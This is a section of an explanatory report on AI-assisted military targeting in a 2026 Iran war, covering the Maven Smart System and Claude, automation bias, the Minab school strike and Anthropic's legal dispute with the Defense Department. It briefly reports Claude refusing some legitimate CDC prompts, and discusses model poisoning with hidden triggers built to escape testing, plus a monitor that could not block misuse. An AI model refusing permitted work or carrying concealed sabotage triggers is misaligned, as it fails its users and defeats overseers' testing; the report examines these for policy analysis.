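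| Adoption feeds an arms race | Rivals speed up or drop safeguards in response to American deployments | Rivals keep to the same pace whatever the United States does |
| AI removes the check of refusal | AI takes over tasks that people could have refused, under one chain of command | People outside that chain can inspect and stop the systems |
| Law-following AI restores a check | Models refuse clearly unlawful orders in realistic trials and carry out lawful ones | Models obey once an order comes with a weak legal opinion, or often refuse lawful orders |
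| Institutions set the pace | The same model gives very different results in agencies with different staff, data and procedures | New models quickly improve results everywhere without reorganisation |

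## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. American planners used the Maven Smart System, which then drew on Anthropic's Claude, to help choose targets. The campaign offers some of the first wartime evidence on whether frontier models give a military an advantage and whether people still have time to check targets before attacking them. Most of that evidence comes from officials' statements, unnamed sources and news reports. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how the system had performed.

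### From drone video to a command system

Project Maven began because drones in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars recorded more video than the military's trained analysts could watch, and some of it went unwatched. In 2017 the Defense Department set out to have computer-vision models, which find and label objects in images, search the video first. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, replaced it and has been the main contractor since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington.

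"Maven" now refers to the whole programme, including the computer-vision models. The Maven Smart System is the software in which staff use those models together with other data. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report by Toh and Ayoub (2026), states that the military had already used Maven's tools to find targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine.

The language model came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude to classified networks, and Claude was supplying the system's language-model functions when the Iran war began. The department has since ordered Claude's removal in a dispute over contract terms.

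On March 9, 2026, ten days into the war, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a "program of record", an approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. His memo also moved it to the department's central AI office. For fiscal year 2027 the department requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. A source told Vincent in November that the Army colonel appointed to run the system was no longer in the post.

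### From sensor data to a strike

A target is a place, object or person that planners have listed for possible attack, and a strike is an attack on a target. A target may never be attacked, or it may take several strikes.

Computer-vision models, rather than language models, search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around anything that may be a target. Analysts then confirm or correct the labels. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The models have probably improved since then, but newer figures are not public.

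The software combines radar, intercepted signals, images and documents on a single map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Claude probably let staff question the combined data in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology officer, said language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

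Accounts conflict on Claude's role in **nomination**, the step at which someone proposes a target. The Jerusalem Post, relaying earlier American reporting, wrote that Claude suggested hundreds of targets and supplied precise coordinates. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Both could be true. If an officer asked for missile sites in a certain area, Claude could have returned entries that analysts had put in the database years earlier, and a reporter might reasonably call that suggesting targets. No public document confirms that Claude was used this way.

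**Ranking.** The Jerusalem Post reports that the system as a whole scored and prioritised targets in real time, so it is unclear how much of this Claude did. A separate recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out a strike, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials said they relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons.

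**Legal and collateral review.** The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and to refrain from attacking if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. In the US military, specialists estimate harm to nearby civilians, lawyers advise, and a commander decides. Maven can show civilian populations on the same screen as available forces. Published accounts of Claude's work in Iran describe targets, coordinates and priorities, but not legal judgements.

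With Maven, a person selects the target and orders the strike, and can do both in the same program. Maven therefore differs from an autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Toh and Ayoub note that commanders and operators are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently.

**Damage assessment.** Operators can watch a strike's effects through the same video feeds. Analysts then assess the damage in stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. This stage is the most likely to reveal why a target was wrong from the start.

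### Counting targets and strikes

Officials and commentators have put several large numbers on the campaign, and they do not all count the same thing.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets generated and ranked | Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post |
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | CSIS |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Strikes | Kane and Chaudhry, citing Pentagon data |
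| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | Arms Control Association, citing the White House |
| 300 to 500 a day | Targets, from the third week on | Al-Monitor, citing CSIS |
| 5,000 in a day | Targets | Kane and Chaudhry, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* |

The system is said to have generated about 1,000 targets on the first day, and the military to have struck about 1,000 in the same 24 hours. It is probable that writers have merged two counts or that planners were working from a longer list, since the figures would otherwise mean that people rejected almost nothing. The share of proposed targets that reviewers turn down would be one of the best signs of whether they were exercising judgement, but nobody has published it.

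The White House's April 8 count is the better guide to the whole campaign because it breaks the targets down by type, including more than 2,000 for command and control. If 13,000 is the number of targets, there were probably more strikes than that. The average is about 342 targets a day, which is consistent with the daily pace of 300 to 500 that CSIS observed.

The figure of 5,000 looks like an estimate of what the system could do. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. It also quotes an unnamed intelligence official in Manson's book, who said that language models add a fivefold increase in speed to the tenfold increase from computer vision. Applying that fivefold increase to 1,000 targets would give 5,000. None of these accounts describes the military striking 5,000 targets in one day in Iran.

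The tenfold claim is hard to reconcile with Kane and Chaudhry's statement that the tempo "more than doubled" that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Staffing may explain part of the discrepancy. CSIS quotes an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of a 2003 cell with more than 2,000. Output per person may therefore have grown much more than total output. The assessment covered only exercises, though, and matching the earlier cell's speed does not show that the smaller one made as few mistakes.

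### How long a review could take

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That does not mean that someone had 86 seconds to judge each target, because many people can review targets at once. Suppose that each target needs 20 minutes of one person's time:

- 1,000 × 20 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 person-hours
- 333 ÷ 8 hours = about 42 eight-hour shifts

Forty-two shifts is not many for a command running a war, so the first day's volume does not by itself prove that nobody checked the targets.

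The time available to review each target depends heavily on how many people do the checking. If a cell of 20 people each work one eight-hour shift, they have 160 person-hours a day, which allows 9.6 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and just under two minutes at 5,000. A military that uses Maven to shrink its targeting staff therefore gives up time it could have spent on review, although much of the old staff's time went on gathering data.

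The example leaves out work done before the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays Washington Post reporting, says officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years. If planners had reviewed 1,000 targets over the 30 days before the attack, the work would have taken only about 11 person-hours a day. But the article also says that planners added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the war, and that each target came with large amounts of intelligence, some of it years old. Reviewing a target early saves time on the day of the attack only if the facts about it have not changed since.

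The 20-minute figure is also an assumption. A radar station in open desert may take less time, and a building in a town may take hours. Lawyers, imagery analysts and weapons specialists check different things and cannot easily replace one another, so a shortage in one group could delay or weaken the whole process even if the total hours looked adequate.

### Automation bias

Even reviewers with enough time may not use it to look for errors. Researchers were studying this problem, called automation bias, in experiments well before language models existed.

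In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, and students could always check the instruments themselves, which were fully reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event roughly 40% of the time, while students without an aid missed only about 3% of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about two thirds of the time.

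Both mistakes have counterparts in targeting. If the software does not flag that a building has become a clinic, a reviewer might not notice either. A reviewer might also approve a target because the software ranked it highly, even though a recent photograph contradicts the ranking.

Students in a simulator are poor substitutes for trained analysts. A later experiment was closer to the military setting but also used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short training course could therefore make some users trust AI too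 much.

Kane and Chaudhry think language models make the problem worse because they write fluent recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked lists. That is plausible, since a precise coordinate looks the same whether the intelligence behind it is a week or ten years old. They also cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark is less useful here because it tested older models on general knowledge, whereas Maven gives a model access to military data.

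Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 warned of a related problem, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments partly support this worry, since they show that a person who can say no will not necessarily notice when they should. The experiments did not measure how often American officers in the Iran war wrongly deferred to Maven.

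### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. According to one account, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, but according to another, they reported 168 deaths in total. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a count of 156 civilians, including 120 children.

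#### What went wrong

The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that it became physically separate from the base between 2013 and 2016, with its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds. Just Security, a legal website, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target.

A US intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant computer systems did not share data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this to the Los Angeles Times, which described the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two main failures investigators had found.

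The military then had another chance to catch the mistake. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July) cites sources who said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that doing so contributed directly to the strike. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform, with instructions to reverify old intelligence.

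These accounts rest mostly on unnamed officials, but they agree on the main cause. In March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated data. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the finding through its own sources and described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reached a compatible conclusion in September, finding that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound next door. The mission also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in this strike and in another at Lamerd. The White House rejected the report, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite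 possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in the two strikes, 22 of them at Lamerd. That leaves 156 at Minab, the same number O'Connor gives.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The reported warnings strengthen that argument, since it is hard to call a check infeasible when the software was prompting for one.

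#### The official investigation

The Defense Department has not published its findings. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the site of the school had been hit. Analysts finished the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, but as of early July nobody had ordered the third. Cohen's sources called the failure to order it unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

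Cohen reports two explanations. One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control" and leaders remembered an earlier Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that had contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. A US official said an independent inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. The first source disagreed, saying the inquiry and the third stage could have gone ahead at the same time.

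The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. The official said the failures went back years and needed further examination. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. Asked whether he would release the findings, Trump doubted that any report could be conclusive. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections. O'Connor wrote on November 26 that the Pentagon still had not released it.

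The delay does practical as well as political harm. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes.

#### Whether AI had a part

The evidence does not show that AI caused the strike. The wrong label dated from when the building belonged to the base, and people left it in place for years. People also bypassed the warnings. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed human error. O'Connor mentions reports of "an over-reliance on AI" but does not say which system was involved or at what step. The headline of O'Connor's article is stronger than its contents, since former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed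 to do.

Maven or Claude may have taken the school's entry from the database and ranked it for attack. The New York Times reported that investigators were examining whether AI had played a role. Nothing published so far shows that it did, and the military's use of Maven that day is not enough to prove it.

The reported sequence is also a poor example of automation bias. In the experiments, people accepted a machine's output when they should have checked it. If Cohen's sources are right, commanders at Minab went ahead despite the software's instruction to check.

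AI may still have contributed indirectly. A command that can process 1,000 targets a day may come to expect that many, and then treat a request to verify old intelligence as an obstacle. That fits the sources' account of a rush. But commanders have also rushed at the start of wars fought without AI, so this explanation can't be confirmed without evidence that Maven raised the number of targets leaders demanded. No such evidence is public.

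One can also argue that the military used too little automation, or used it in the wrong place. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite images with earlier ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Software could help find a new wall or playground in a pair of images, and ordinary data sharing would have been enough to connect the 2019 note to the target's file.

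### Precision and volume

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it should spare civilians. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". If software gathers the information, a task that took up 97% of analysts' time, they can spend more time on analysis. Better data can also show that civilians are present, and faster decisions let forces attack before a target moves into a crowd. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools were helping leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

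The Minab strike shows a limit of this argument, because precise weapons reduce harm from misses but not from choosing the wrong target. The UN mission concluded that the missile hit the intended building.

Critics of the speed of AI-assisted targeting include Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He told O'Connor that operators have exceedingly little time to review intelligence, so mistakes will follow. He added that when software does most of the combining of intelligence, a single design flaw can cause problems across many targets. A bad rule for matching old records to new coordinates, for example, could affect hundreds of targets, rather than the one affected when an analyst misreads a photograph.

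Both sides can be right, because the number of wrong strikes depends on both the error rate and the number of targets. Suppose an older process would have struck 3,000 targets with 1% of them wrong, and a faster one strikes 13,000 with 0.5% wrong. The faster process has half the error rate but produces 65 wrong strikes instead of 30. These error rates are invented, since the real ones are unknown.

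Supporters could object that the comparison is unfair if the military would have struck the same 13,000 targets anyway over a longer period. This objection has some merit. Sources cited by Axios said Cooper had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, so speed partly served to bring strikes forward. But a slower campaign leaves more time to discover that an entry on the list is wrong, or to end the war before that target is struck. A command that runs out of good targets may also be tempted to add weaker ones.

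The exhausted list also matters for the claim of military advantage. Maven appears to have helped the United States strike many targets quickly, but nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Iran's continued attacks do not show that AI failed at targeting, because targeting is only one part of winning a war.

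Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, considers checking the results more important than choosing between human and machine. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those errors faster. He says a military cannot know whether AI tools help or harm unless it assesses the effects of the operations that use them.

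The department has been cutting back the work that could supply those answers. In 2022, under President Biden, it adopted a plan to place civilian-harm specialists in its commands and create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past incidents and advise on preventing new ones. In early 2025, news organisations reported that the department under Hegseth was moving to close the centre and the Pentagon office responsible for the policy. By March 2026, Toh and Ayoub wrote, the Pentagon had "sharply curtailed" both its assessment of risks to civilians and its testing of major weapons systems.

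The wrong label and the missed note predate these cuts by years, so the cuts alone do not explain Minab. But staff whose job was to look for schools and hospitals might have insisted on new images of a site beside homes in a town, or given more weight to the warnings. Lewis also suggests building some of that work into the software. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

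## The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

On February 27, 2026, the day before the Iran campaign began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that buying from it endangers national security. Military staff were still using Claude through the Maven Smart System when the war began. The two sides had disagreed about whether a company that sells an AI model to the military may prohibit lawful uses of it.

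Much of the story is public because Anthropic sued. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which reviews the emails, memos and sworn statements. Many of the technical facts come from Anthropic's executives, but the government did not dispute them.

### From praise to an ultimatum

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one, and by January 2026 it allowed uses including offensive cyber operations.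 But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly meant using Claude to kill without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Under such a clause, the department must still obey the law, but the seller cannot add limits of its own. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

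Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft language from December to March. Lin described the private talks as respectful throughout. Two episodes nevertheless worried the department:

- Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him on December 4 that officials would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its prohibitions.
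- An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connect this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3.

Anthropic suggested that the second episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about morality, legality or Claude's ability to do the task. The phone call is harder to dismiss because, even if Anthropic meant it as a concession, a commander would have good reason to fear needing a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation.

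On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential.

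Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced the ban on social media, giving agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase out Claude. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

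Agencies began complying the same day, when the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration later sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed off on the designation on March 3. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

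### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If the company had been able to do that, the department would have had a strong case for removing it.

According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude running on the department's systems, or see what staff asked it. A deployed model is essentially a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that developers set through training, and it does not change by itself. To update the model, Anthropic had to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test before deciding whether to install it.

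The commercial version of Claude has live safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded risk scores. The monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The two prohibitions were therefore only promises in a contract. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, no Anthropic safeguard would have stopped it, and the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a news report.

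The government gradually abandoned its original claim that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. Michael still gave this warning in a declaration of March 17, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates, and government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Lin took the changing explanations as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. Officials may instead have misunderstood the technology, but they could have found that out by asking Anthropic before they designated it.

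### What a maker can do before delivery

The government's remaining worry was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version. A company has the most control over a model before delivery, when it chooses the training examples and decides which answers to reward. The resulting tendencies stay in the weights wherever the model runs, and nobody can yet inspect the weights and list everything the model will do.

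In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice. The episode shows that a company's earlier design choices can unintentionally interrupt an agency's work.

Testing is the main defence. It should catch a model that often refuses realistic military requests, but it is much weaker against behaviour designed to appear rarely. Suppose a hidden fault appears at random on one prompt in a million. After 100,000 test prompts, the chance that testers have never seen it is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. They would need roughly three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A saboteur could also choose a trigger that testers would never think to try.

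The worry makes technical sense, but it applies to every company that supplies a frontier model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. A company that planned secret sabotage would have had little reason to argue in public about its contract first. A milder possibility is that Anthropic would openly train later versions to decline some military tasks. Tests could detect that fairly easily, even in the short time the 30-day target allows, and the department could keep the old version or buy another model.

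### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic at about the same time, so the company had to sue in two courts. The first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under it. The two courts reached opposite results within a month.

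| | District court in San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252 | Exclusion under section 4713 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| Milder measures | Officials did not seriously consider them | The secretary could choose a complete break |
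| Advance notice | The Constitution required it | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against protected speech | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term was the cause |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the department, 2–1 |

#### The district court

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, such as inserting malicious code. Openly insisting on a contract term is quite different, and she thought that treating a company as an adversary for doing so would leave almost no limit on the secretary's power.

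She also found that officials had skipped safeguards required by Congress and the department's own regulations. Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were unavailable and explain why to congressional committees, but in his letters he only asserted this. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order for military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

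On free speech, Lin thought the government would not have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Michael's memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company's risk level had risen. The department had also worked with the same two prohibitions for about two years without recording any supply chain concern.

The government answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that officials acted only when it refused the contract term. Lin replied that officials now said the danger of poisoning existed regardless of the contract's terms, so signing would not have saved the company. The officials' position is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which offered to spare Anthropic if it signed.

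Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. Her ruling does not require anyone to buy Claude, and the Defense Department may choose another supplier under ordinary purchasing rules.

#### The appeals court

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals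 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. The 2018 law refers to "any person" where the older one refers to an adversary, and it covers someone who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that this definition requires no bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

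They responded to the technical evidence by considering future versions of Claude. Anthropic had no kill switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department would need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They also thought Hegseth could remove Claude altogether without first doing a slow and expensive study of every contractor's use of it.

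The majority treated the lack of advance notice as harmless because the department sent its supporting materials on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and refused on June 3 to change its decision. The majority also agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the department had acted because of the rejected contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the statute as covering only deliberate subversion and deception, because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage". Bot Mutiny quotes her view that the law was never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

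The majority's argument is strongest on the text, because Congress chose broader words in 2018. But if training a model counts as manipulating it, every company that makes a frontier model qualifies, and the statute gives little guidance on which ones the secretary may exclude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to different threats.

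#### Where the rulings conflict

The D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older statute, so the two rulings can stand together. The disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court, because he offered to leave Anthropic alone if it signed, despite its public criticism. The government's later actions give more support to Lin. A disputed clause in a military contract does not explain why the housing finance agency had to drop Claude, or why a firm that sells boots to the Army could not buy software from Anthropic. Lin's case covered those broader measures, but the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed did not include them. My best reading of the evidence is that Anthropic's refusal to sign probably set off the punishment, and the public argument probably made it harsher.

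On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The case was still open in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

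The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. Civilian agencies can use Claude again, but the Defense Department can keep it out of its own systems and what contractors supply for them.

### Who should set the limits

The department holds that the elected government should decide how the military uses its tools. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts can enforce at least some of those laws, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier could add prohibitions, commanders would have to plan around several companies' rules, each of which might change with the company's leadership. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, stresses the uncertainty this creates when the military depends on the product. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he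 accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to one that sells a critical system while keeping control over its lawful military uses.

Anthropic holds that a maker may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic knows better than its customers how its models fail, and Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from this knowledge and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. He also argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully obtain millions of scattered records about where people go and what they buy. Before AI, it could not have paid enough analysts to combine them into a profile of every person, so legislators had less reason to prohibit such profiling.

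Whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon is largely a technical question that the department could test, and the answer may change as models improve. The objection to unelected executives making the decision has more force when the issue is whether the government should be allowed to compile profiles of Americans, because that is a political choice. The department can say that Congress should close any gap in the law. Anthropic can answer that Congress may take years, and that until then the executive branch's own lawyers will mostly decide what is lawful.

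The principles are compatible as long as either side can walk away. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it did not want Claude on Anthropic's terms. The department could then have used another model without restrictions, and Anthropic could have kept its limits. That would have settled the contract dispute, though the department would have lost the model it was already using. Punishing Anthropic as well requires a further justification, either a real security risk or a need to deter other companies from refusing. Lin found no credible evidence of a security risk, and deterring other companies is close to what Henderson feared.

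### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. The contract language it published allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It prohibits the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

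The weapons clause resembles Anthropic's prohibition, but it depends on rules that the government can change on its own, whereas changing Anthropic's prohibition would have required both parties to agree. If the department rewrote its policy to require less human control, the contract would allow uses that it now forbids. Trump has since ordered a new version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

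OpenAI also described a "safety layer" of technical protections, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business, so his view deserves somewhat less weight. If OpenAI does run safeguards that can block requests, it has more technical control over military use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The department accepted that arrangement while accusing Anthropic of seeking a veto, which suggests that officials cared more about the stated legal permission than about a company's technical ability to refuse requests.

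Competition among the eight vendors cleared for classified networks in May 2026 weakens the position of any company that wants to limit how its model is used. If the company refuses a use, a rival will probably accept it, so the company would lose the contract without preventing the use. A refusal would still matter if the company's model were much better than the others for the task, or if several companies refused together.

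### The vendor clauses in NSPM-11

The clauses in NSPM-11 that bar vendors from disabling or altering military systems address the fear in Michael's memo. For a model like Claude Gov, a ban on remote interference would mostly forbid what the vendor already had no technical means to do. The ban matters more when a company runs the model on its own servers, where it could change the software or cut off access. In both cases, the company still influences the model through training. The government can reduce that influence only by testing thoroughly, specifying what it wants the model to do, or training its own.

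The clause also does not address the original disagreement, because a contract could forbid the vendor to interfere with a running system and still prohibit mass surveillance. The "any lawful use" order, not the clause, removes such limits on use.

### Dependence in both directions

The dispute partly tests the worry that officials will hesitate to restrict companies they depend on. They cut off a supplier just before a war, even though its model was part of the Maven Smart System. But they restricted it for placing too many limits on AI. Whether they would act as firmly against a supplier that was careless about safety is unknown.

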